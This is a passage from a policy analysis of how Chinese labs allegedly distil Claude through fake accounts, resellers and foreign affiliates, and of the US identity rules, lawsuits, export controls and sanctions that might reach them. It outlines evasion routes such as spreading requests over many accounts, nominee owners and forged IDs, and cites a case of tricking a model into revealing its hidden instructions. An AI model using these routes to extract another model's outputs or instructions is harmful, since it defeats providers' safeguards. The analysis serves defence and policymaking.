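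The rule does not appear to be in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, also treats the final version as still to come.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main basis for the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks rest on his own earlier order. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that drafted the rule, lists that order as relevant, so the department could still finish that part. According to VOVE ID, the bureau had made know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of some export licences for advanced chips by January 2026. Those checks would affect companies that buy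 or rent the chips, but not someone who sends prompts to Claude.

### Why a training threshold misses piggybacking

Answering the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post would have taken about 3 × 10²² to 8 × 10²² FLOP, if Claude uses 100 billion active parameters. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than a thousand times higher:

10²⁶ / (8 × 10²²) = 1,250

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²²) ≈ 3,300

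Even Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would fall short by a factor of 130 to 330 on the same assumptions.

The gap is far wider for a single account. Moonshot's accounts averaged 56 relayed requests in ten days, or roughly 1 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per account. A programmer who uses 5 million tokens a day needs 10¹⁸ FLOP daily, several times what a Moonshot account needed over all ten days. A threshold low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would therefore also catch a large share of ordinary customers.

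The threshold also applies only to training, and Claude was answering questions. A lab would normally train its student model later, on other chips. The proposed rule defines training broadly enough to include that step, but it would apply only if the lab rented the chips from an American company and the model was large enough. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold, so a lab could rent American chips to train a model of that size without triggering a report.

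### Does the rule cover access to models?

The identity checks have no threshold, so they could help even if the training reports don't. But they apply only to infrastructure as a service, which the rule defines as computing that lets customers run "software that is not predefined", including their own operating systems and applications. Someone who uses Claude through Anthropic's API or Bedrock can't do this, and an aggregator such as OpenRouter mainly passes messages along. On a plain reading, the rule covers none of these services.

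The department's explanation of the rule, however, supports a broader reading. It says the definition includes every service that gives a customer access to hardware someone else controls, such as proxy services and content delivery networks. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues, highlights this "expansive" definition. If a proxy service counts, a lawyer could argue that a model's API does too, but a court would give more weight to the definition itself than to the explanation. Companies that commented on an earlier notice also disagreed about whether the rule should cover cloud services that offer finished software.

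Some products combine access to models with access to computers. An AWS account gives access to rented servers as well as Bedrock, so AWS would probably have to verify even a foreign customer who only wanted Bedrock. That customer might therefore have to prove its identity to use Claude through AWS but not to use the same model through Anthropic. Some model APIs also include a small virtual computer on which customers can run their own code, which is much closer to renting a server than just querying a model.

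### Checks designed for model access

A rule for model access could depend on how much a customer spends, how new the account is and whether the customer resells access. No US rule sets such tiers. The amounts below are only an illustration:

| Customer | What the seller checks | What the account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Spends up to $20 a month | Working payment method and phone number | Low daily limit, no resale |
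| Spends $20 to $1,000 a month | Legal name and country | Ordinary limits, no resale |
| Spends more than $1,000 a month | Company registration, parent companies, people in control, intended use | High limits, no resale |
| Resells access, at any volume | The same, plus its checks on its own customers | Resale |

A new account would start in the lowest tier unless its owner completed a fuller check. The seller would add up spending across linked accounts, such as those that share a card, just as banks do with cash deposits.

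Without this last step, the tiers would do little. At $5 per million tokens and 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per request, each of Alibaba's accounts would have spent about $1,300 to $3,200 a month at its peak rate. A $1,000 limit would catch them, but Alibaba could get the same number of answers by spreading its requests over 4,500 to 11,250 accounts instead of about 3,500. Moonshot's accounts spent only $8 to $21 a month on relayed requests, so most of them might stay in the lowest tier.

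Aggregators would have to pass on some information with each request. This could be a fixed ID number for each customer, the country where the customer is based, the country of its majority owner, and whether the aggregator had verified these details. Anthropic could then block one customer without blocking everyone on OpenRouter.

The aggregator would keep the customer's name in its own files and release it only for a documented investigation. This would protect customers' privacy and the aggregator's business, since Anthropic might use the names to win those customers for itself. The aggregator could also give the same customer different numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and let an independent auditor match them when both companies reported suspicious activity.

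The Department of Commerce would rely largely on cloud providers to certify each year that their programmes met the rule and to track how often they had failed to verify a customer. The department could inspect the programmes and request audits, and it asked for comments on making audits compulsory. CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works with AI companies, publish guidance on verifying business customers. Guidance would be quicker to introduce than a rule, but companies could ignore it.

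An independent auditor could test the checks by trying to open accounts with false papers. It could also reinvestigate a random sample of verified customers. If 20 of 400 had used false identities, the auditor could estimate that about 5% of all verified customers had, with a margin of error of around two percentage points. Repeating this estimate regularly would show whether the checks were improving.

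### A Singapore affiliate of a barred company

Suppose a Chinese AI lab that Anthropic refuses to serve sets up a company called Merlion Data in Singapore. If Merlion rented chips from AWS, the Commerce rule would require AWS to verify the identities of Merlion and its beneficial owners, but not to turn Merlion away.

AWS might not even learn about the lab, because beneficial owners under the rule are individuals, not companies. If the lab has many shareholders and none owns a quarter of it, the ownership test may identify nobody. The control test might identify only Merlion's director, who could be a Singaporean with no obvious connection to the lab.

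Under the design for model access, providers would ask for a customer's parent companies, which suits Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese ownership better. Suppose the lab owns 40% of Merlion directly and 60% of a holding company that owns another 30% of Merlion. If Anthropic checked only direct owners, it would find the 40% stake and approve the account. Counting the indirect stake brings the lab's share to 40% + 60% × 30% = 58%, so Anthropic would refuse.

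If the lab pays a local person to hold all the shares in name only, this check fails too. Singapore requires companies to record who really controls them, but the central register of controllers isn't public, so an American provider can't consult it. Anthropic would have to find other signs, such as payments from the lab or staff who log in from its offices.

Identity checks would therefore stop a careless affiliate but only make a careful one more expensive to use. They would also lead Anthropic to refuse a Chinese-owned shipping company in Singapore that only wants help with its invoices, because Anthropic's ownership ban covers that company.

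### A reseller with honest and barred customers

Suppose a reseller serves 1,000 programmers and one barred lab that sends 60% of the traffic. If the reseller is a registered aggregator, Anthropic receives a customer number with every request. Anthropic can see that most of the traffic comes from one customer, ask the aggregator to confirm who that is, and block the lab without cutting off the programmers.

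Anthropic would refuse a transfer station that tried to register, so the station would instead send the lab's requests through, say, 300 accounts bought from real people. All 300 owners could have passed an identity check, and none of them would be the lab.

If each person could have only one verified account, the reseller would have to find another 300 people after a ban. Anthropic could also ask the account owners who had paid them. The honest programmers would lose access along with the lab, although most of them would have been breaking Anthropic's rules too.

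The Commerce rule might help investigators identify a reseller through its server. A reseller abroad that rented its server from an American cloud provider would have to identify itself to that provider, even though the provider never handled its account with Anthropic. Investigators who traced the traffic to the server could then ask the provider for the reseller's name. The reseller could avoid this by renting from a local company in Hong Kong.

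### A student with a prepaid card

A student in Jakarta pays for Claude with a prepaid card and spends $15 a month on help with her programming course. The card may reveal nothing about who she is. Under the tiers above, she could keep using Claude without showing a passport, because her account is small and she doesn't resell access.

If she rented even a tiny American server for a class project, the Commerce rule would require the cloud provider to collect her personal details and verify her identity before opening the account. But a lab that sent millions of prompts to Anthropic might face no check under the same rule.

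Her spending looks just like that of one of Moonshot's accounts. Anthropic could leave her alone and look for groups of accounts that behave alike, rather than demand a passport from everyone in the lowest tier. If Anthropic wrongly linked her account to such a group, she could show a document to get the account back.

### False documents

Several companies told the Department of Commerce that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports the aim of keeping hackers off American servers but argues that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective.

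Forged identity documents have become cheap. The technology site 404 Media reported in 2024 that a website was selling realistic images of them for $15, and that one had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Video checks or comparisons with government records make forgery harder, but they don't reveal that a real person has sold her identity.

Experience in banking suggests that identity checks on companies can fail too. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a test in which people posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identity document. International standards already required these checks, but many firms had little reason to follow them.

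Large banks can also fail to monitor their customers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024. According to the Justice Department, it had left $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored over about six years, and three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, which gives other banks a reason to take the rules more seriously. A similar duty on aggregators would also need to carry penalties.

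Banks' reports have a mixed record. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found in 2018 that investigators followed up on about 4% of the reports from the banks it studied. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2020 that more than 70% of staff at six law-enforcement agencies had used such reports in money-laundering investigations. Both findings can be true because investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank again.

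Bank checks therefore seem better at helping investigators afterwards than at keeping criminals out, and the same would probably be true of checks on access to AI models. An identity check won't stop someone with a false name from sending the first million prompts, but the card, phone number and identity document used to open the account could help investigators connect it to other accounts and eventually to a lab.

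### Cost and privacy

The Department of Commerce estimated that checking a new customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Its estimate for the whole rule ranges from about $270,000 to $171 million a year. The high figure assumes the rule would affect 1,837 companies, which works out to about $93,000 each. That amount would hurt a small reseller far more than Amazon, and 99% of the telecommunications resellers in the estimate have fewer than 500 employees. The proposal would let a small reseller adopt its supplier's programme instead of writing its own.

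These figures are a poor guide for model providers, because the department assumed that each company would need to check only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in six months. Checking that many at $39 each would cost about $445 million, so a provider would have to automate most checks or limit them to larger customers. Checking only customers who spend more than $1,000 a month would cost $3.9 million if there were 100,000 of them.

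Every check also creates a record that someone can steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Such documents would be even more sensitive at an AI company, which may also hold the customer's private conversations. Linking the two could put a journalist or dissident in danger.

A provider can reduce the risk by keeping only the result of the check. The Commerce rule would let it keep a description of a document instead of a copy, but it would still need to keep the identifying details. An outside identity service could keep those details and send the AI company only a confirmation, but then a single breach could affect the customers of many companies. Limiting full checks to large customers and resellers protects more people than either method, because most users never hand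 over a passport.

### Customers who go elsewhere

Companies also warned the Department of Commerce that restrictions on foreign customers would drive business to foreign cloud providers. This is a serious objection for rented chips, since a company in Singapore can get similar chips from a local seller. Customers could even switch to a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud provider, because the rule doesn't count such a subsidiary as a US provider.

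Claude is harder to replace. Anthropic decides which companies may offer it, so it could require AWS, Google and Microsoft to run the same identity checks, and a customer who disliked them could not legally get the model elsewhere. The customer could still switch to a different model. Someone who needs a contract summarized may find a Chinese open-weight model good enough, and can run it without opening an account with its developer. A lab that wants to train its own model on the outputs of the strongest one available would lose more by switching.

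If Anthropic alone introduced strict checks, the lab could turn to OpenAI or Google. A common standard would remove that option, at least among American companies. Egan and Heim want the US to work with other governments so that customers can't avoid the checks by going abroad. For model access, Singapore would be among the most useful partners, because an affiliate can register there and a reseller can rent a server.

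## Which laws and sanctions can reach it?

Anthropic may be able to use identity checks to decide whom to refuse, but to hold a lab accountable for what it has already collected, it would have to sue or persuade a government to act. No American court appears to have decided a leading AI developer's claim that a rival distilled its model, so lawyers have to reason from cases about copied websites, stolen files and fake accounts.

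### Breach of contract

Anthropic would have to show that it had an agreement with the lab, that the lab broke the agreement, and that Anthropic lost something as a result. A lab employee who opens an account and clicks "I agree" has probably made a contract, even under a false name. Training a competing model on the answers would then break that contract.

The claim is weaker when the lab buys access from a reseller, because the account belongs to someone else. Anthropic would have to prove that the reseller acted for the lab, or that the lab knowingly caused the reseller to break its agreement with Anthropic. A company that buys transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, may have no agreement with Anthropic.

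Damages would also be hard to prove, because a lab that paid the list price gave Anthropic its usual revenue, and a court would want evidence that particular customers later left for the lab's model. A judge could order the lab to stop, but couldn't recall a model whose weights are already on the internet.

The lab could also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims against a company that copied public posts from X, because X was trying to control material it held no copyright in. Anthropic could reply that Claude's answers aren't public, since only account holders receive them.

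### Copyright in the answers

American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so Claude's answer to a short question is probably not copyrighted. If a user contributed enough of their own writing for the output to qualify, the user would own the copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights they have in the outputs to their customers, which leaves the companies little to sue over.

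Training a competing product on material written by people can infringe copyright. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross, which had used summaries by Thomson Reuters editors to build a rival legal search tool. Ross appealed the ruling.

Other countries treat authorship differently. Since 1988, British law has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author, and it gives the copyright to whoever arranged for the work to be created. That could be Anthropic or the user. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had written and refined the prompts for an image was its author. That approach favours users over model providers.

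### Trade secrets

US law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained, used or disclosed it improperly. Lying to get the information counts as improper, but reverse engineering a product does not.

Claude's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, since Anthropic sells them to millions of people who may publish them. Hidden reasoning is much more likely to qualify, because Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt it and withhold it from customers, and a competitor would find it useful. A lab accused of extracting it might argue that this was reverse engineering, but using false accounts would weaken that defence.

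Anthropic could also argue that a huge collection of answers reveals something that no single answer does. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website open to anyone. A federal appeals court held that the public's access to individual quotes didn't automatically make it proper to take so many. However, those quotes came from an existing secret database, while Claude writes each answer afresh.

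Stolen internal documents make a simpler case, but the prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding still partly failed. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of taking more than 2,000 pages of AI secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), a judge later dismissed the economic-espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

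### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was allowed to use the database. Training a model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms therefore probably does not break the law by itself.

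Using a stolen key is a clear violation. Whether using a false account is one is less certain, because Anthropic did let the customer in, though only after the customer lied. Anthropic's case would be strongest against a lab that came back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had sent it a warning letter and blocked its network addresses. A warning letter to DeepSeek or Alibaba could therefore help Anthropic in a later lawsuit, even if the company ignored it.

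Anthropic could bring a civil claim under this Act if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating the accounts would count, but sales lost to the copied model probably would not. OpenEvidence, a smaller American company that makes an AI tool for doctors, made similar arguments when it sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used another person's medical credentials to get in and then tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions.

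Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying about something important. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor had lied to win a job but done the work it was paid for, and the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to one a lab might raise, that it paid full price and Anthropic lost nothing. Prosecutors would still have to establish that access to Claude counts as property. CNAS also says that selling fraudulent credentials may be a crime in many countries, and that handling the payments could be money laundering.

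### Why chip export rules don't plainly cover a prompt

US export rules apply when someone sends a controlled chip, program or piece of technical information abroad. When an engineer in Hangzhou asks Claude to fix a web page, the chips running Claude and its weights stay in Virginia, and only text crosses the border. The text might need a licence if it explained how to make advanced chips, but an ordinary answer would not.

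The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the main US export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). CNAS reports that the bureau takes the same view of answers sent through an API.

Z.ai's history illustrates the gap. The bureau put the company on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. American companies need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on that list. Yet Anthropic says that Z.ai was collecting Claude's reasoning 17 months after the listing.

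The US government has used export law once to restrict access to a finished model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences to offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreigner. The letter reportedly relied on controls concerning foreign military intelligence, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department fully rescinded the controls, so Anthropic may have kept the limits on Mythos for other reasons.

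Members of both parties questioned the letter's legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology firm, sued. The episode suggests that the US government thinks it can restrict model access when it wants to. But a licence requirement would do little to stop a lab that signs up as an American or uses an American's API key.

### The November rule on remote access

A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers some remote use of chips. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for a company based in China or another listed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers can't avoid the threshold by splitting the computing between linked sites.

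The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips. Of the alleged campaigns, only the largest, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, comes near the threshold. If Claude has 100 billion active parameters and the chips run at a tenth of their top speed, those exchanges would have kept 380 to 960 chips busy for three months. Moonshot's 23 million would have needed 60 to 150.

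The rule also concerns chip exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not normally apply to Claude on a server in Virginia, but it could apply if Claude ran in Tokyo. The department says computing can be "for" a Chinese company even when the data centre's direct customer is not Chinese, if that customer trains models for the Chinese company or provides models to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

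It is unclear whether "providing" a model includes answering prompts or only means handing over a copy. The supplier must also know about the Chinese company. The rule presumes that the supplier knows if a data centre refuses to share information about its customers. But if a lab falsely signed up as a Singapore design studio, the data centre's honest records would still list it as one.

The department claims some of this was already illegal. Its 2023 rules required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China, and it now says this requirement always covered renting to such a company. But Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that in 2023 the department wrote that it was still considering how to deal with rented computing. A data centre accused of past violations could use that statement in its defence.

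### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the use of a restricted item over a network, as well as its shipment. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still a proposal in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

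The bill clearly covers a Chinese company that rents controlled chips abroad. CNAS says the bill also covers inference APIs, but that is less certain, since Anthropic could argue that it sells answers rather than access to hardware. The department could avoid this argument by putting advanced models on its control list, but its November rule instead removed the entry for model weights.

The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. WilmerHale notes that the department had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Anyone challenging the rule in court could argue that the department has claimed those powers without waiting for Congress.

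Congress might instead act through the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to add the AI OVERWATCH Act to it, which would ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. This ban would also be about chips, so it would leave the same doubt about whether prompts are covered.

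### Measures aimed at distillation

The White House science office issued its memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. The office found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to help companies defend themselves and to look for ways to hold the operators accountable. The memorandum is a statement of policy and creates no offence or penalty.

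The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a day earlier. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" by listing forms of unauthorised access. According to CNAS, it would require the State Department to assess such attacks regularly and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would then have to decide formally whether each listed party belonged on the Entity List, and the president could freeze that party's assets. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that the draft covered entities in China and Russia. The bill does not appear to have become law.

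The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A common definition would at least make the companies' totals easier to compare.

The administration could add more labs to the Entity List without a new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, officials approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025 but had not published the decision by June 2026 because they feared raising tensions with Beijing.

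Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions in July, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. The sanctions that followed on 19 October were for a different matter, trade-secret theft. They apply to Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan, along with the investor MiraclePlus and three related firms, under a 2023 law against such theft. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan.

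Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the official entries, lists two sanctions on one MiraclePlus fund, a block on its property and a ban on all transactions with it except importing goods. To use the same law against distillation, the government would have to treat model outputs as trade secrets, and Just Security considers it unsettled whether it can. Hidden reasoning would again be the best candidate for trade-secret status.

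The Department of Homeland Security has also ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any other companies' products developed with them. The order became public in October. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), it is based mainly on the risk that Beijing could obtain data from DeepSeek's servers. It would therefore apply even if DeepSeek had never distilled anything.

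CNAS and Just Security both propose that the president declare a national emergency over distillation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He could then forbid American companies to serve named labs, which would avoid the question of whether a model's answer is an export. But the Act doesn't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and a lab could argue that Claude's answers fall under this exception. The Treasury reads the exception as covering only material that already exists when the parties make the deal, which would exclude an answer written on request.

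### China's countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry, which defends distillation as a neutral technique, threatened countermeasures but did not specify them in the statement that Chen and Li reported.

China's response to an earlier American measure was restrained. On 8 June, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies and barred government purchases of products made by 46 others. Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Control And Government Procurement Restrictions On Designated U.S. Companies* says that most were defence firms, which already sold little to China.

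Just Security considers Chinese restrictions on rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, a greater threat than retaliation against American AI labs, which have little business in China to lose. In October, Beijing also proposed limits on exports of some advanced Chinese AI models, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Chinese law lets companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them, so an American cloud provider with business in China could face a lawsuit there for complying with US sanctions.

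### Europe and the Chinese courts

The European Union has no law specifically on distillation. Its trade-secret rules resemble the American ones and also allow people to study a product they obtained lawfully. Its special protection for databases applies to the effort of collecting existing material rather than creating new material, so it probably doesn't cover a model's answers.

The EU's AI Act may be more useful because it requires disclosure. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is open. In the official template, they state whether they used data generated by other AI models and name those models. If Moonshot left Claude out of its summary and regulators could prove that it had trained on Claude's answers, they could fine Moonshot for the omission without deciding who owned those answers.

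Anthropic could also sue in China, where the labs have their money and staff. China's revised unfair-competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. A Chinese judgment would be much easier to collect than an American one. But Anthropic would have to share its evidence with a Chinese court and explain how a company that refuses to sell in China suffered harm there.

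### Labs out of reach and intermediaries within it

What each measure could achieve depends on where the target keeps its money, staff and servers:

| Measure | Lab with no US assets or staff | Intermediary with assets or staff in the US or an allied country |
|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuit | A judgment that is hard to collect | Seized websites, frozen money, access to customer records |
| Criminal charges | Named employees avoid travelling | Possible arrest or extradition |
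| Entity List | Fewer chips and programs, but prompts still get through | Trouble buying American hardware |
| Ban on serving named labs | Little change, since Anthropic already refuses them | Penalties for companies that knowingly carry their requests |
| Blocking sanctions | Loss of dollar payments and American partners | Frozen assets and closed bank accounts |

Alibaba has shares listed in New York and rents out servers in the United States, so a US court order or asset freeze could hurt it badly. DeepSeek has much less to lose in the US. China has no extradition treaty with the US, and its courts have enforced American judgments only occasionally.

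Intermediaries are easier to reach, although many can also be replaced more easily. Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit over stolen keys named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and a court let Microsoft seize a website they used. Singapore and Japan, where Moonshot's accounts appeared to be, have extradition treaties with the US, but the US suspended its treaty with Hong Kong in 2020.

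The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November over suspected diversion of chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the listing should make advanced chips much harder for the company to get. A company like Megaspeed depends on expensive hardware that it can't easily replace under a new name. But a transfer station needs only a rented server and a supply of accounts, so its owners could reopen under another name within days.

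American cloud providers and aggregators can't disappear like that. If Congress or the president banned service to named labs, the government could fine AWS or OpenRouter for knowingly breaking the ban and demand their records. Neither company would be at fault for a request it had no way to recognise as coming from a banned lab, so how well the ban worked would depend on how well they checked their customers.

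## Does the shortcut undo chip export limits, and what would closing it cost?

The case for sanctions on distillation rests largely on the claim that it weakens US chip export limits. The United States limits exports of advanced chips so that Chinese labs have less computing power. A lab that trains on Claude's answers gets back some of what the limits deny it, so cutting off its access should restore their effect. Just Security says that distillation undercuts the chip controls "at the software layer". The argument works only if the limits slow the labs down, a rival's answers make up for missing chips, and providers can stop the labs from getting those answers.

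### Do chip limits slow Chinese labs down?

Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. Export limits are only one reason for the difference, since American companies have also spent heavily on data centres.

Until November 2026, the limits also had a large gap. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but it appeared they could rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as a result. According to Just Security, Chinese labs also carried training data to data centres in South-East Asia, and a senior US official claimed in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese labs' progress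 up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what strictly enforced limits would do.

The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access comes closer to a test. BIS (2026), the department's export-control agency, presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A week after it took effect, a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas computing, it expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries the story, adds that computing available in China could not replace what was lost.

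This is one anonymous person's account of a forecast, and Moonshot may never lose all its overseas computing, since it was already looking for chips to rent in Europe. But the forecast suggests that a leading Chinese lab considers chips a serious constraint.

Losing access to overseas chips would hurt other labs less. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the consultant Paul Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. Labs can also use less computing power by building smaller models. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times as large.

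### Do a rival's answers make up for missing chips?

CNAS argues that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce computing power, because American servers generate the training data. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation "requires access to advanced chips", so chip limits also limit distillation.

Anthropic's claim is too strong if it refers to collecting the answers, because an ordinary computer can send the prompts and Anthropic's own chips generate the answers. Fine-tuning on the answers doesn't need many chips either. If the 16 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes, a thousand Nvidia H800 chips running at 40% of their top speed could train a student model with 30 billion active parameters on all the text once in 19 to 51 hours.

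The claim makes more sense for pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users, which need far more computing power. CNAS agrees that chip limits restrict how much distilled material a lab can use to improve its models.

A simple formula shows how both arguments can be right:

T = [F + (1 − s)E] / C

T is the number of months a lab needs to develop a model, and C is the computing the lab has each month. F is the computing for the final training run, E is the computing for experiments, data and other research, and s is the share of E that the lab saves by using answers from a rival's model.

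Suppose F is 20 units and E is 80, which is close to the split that Denain and Wu found at MiniMax. A lab with 10 units a month needs 10 months. If chip limits leave it with 5 units a month, it needs 20 months. If a rival's answers then spare it a quarter of its research computing, it needs:

T = [20 + 0.75 × 80] / 5 = 16 months

Distillation has cut the lab's delay from chip export limits from ten months to six. It saves computing power, as CNAS says, but the lab still needs a lot of it, as Anthropic says. Halving the lab's chips doubles its development time, with or without distillation.

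The formula also shows why stricter chip limits make distillation more attractive. The same 20-unit saving is worth two months to the lab with 10 units a month and four months to the lab with 5.

The result depends heavily on s, the share of research computing that a rival's answers save. If s is only 5%, the lab with 5 units gains less than a month. Nobody outside the labs has measured s. According to The Straits Times, a US official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

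Anthropic warns that people who overlook distillation will wrongly see Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that export controls have failed. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare this mistake to the Cold War "missile gap", when American officials overestimated Soviet missile production. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the case for export controls hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up.

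### Does cutting off access restore the effect?

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to its delay, The Business Times reports. Another person said such safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. The new chip rule is unlikely to explain GLM-5.5's delay, because the model was already late when the rule took effect on 19 November.

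This is the most direct public evidence that closing access works, but it comes from unnamed people and doesn't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused. A lab that misses a deadline may also find it easier to blame American companies than its own engineering. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that blocking distillation and limiting overseas chips affect different releases. Distilled data matters most in post-training, which developers repeat for updates between major models, while a new flagship model needs a large pre-training run. If he is right, cutting off Claude would delay the next update more than the next generation of models.

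Labs can also switch to distilling another company's models. As Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil, Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta, according to the person who described its delays. Stopping this would require similar safeguards at every company with a model worth copying. CNAS points out that once one Chinese lab's model has picked up an American model's skills, other labs can distil from that model. If its weights are published, they can do so without an account.

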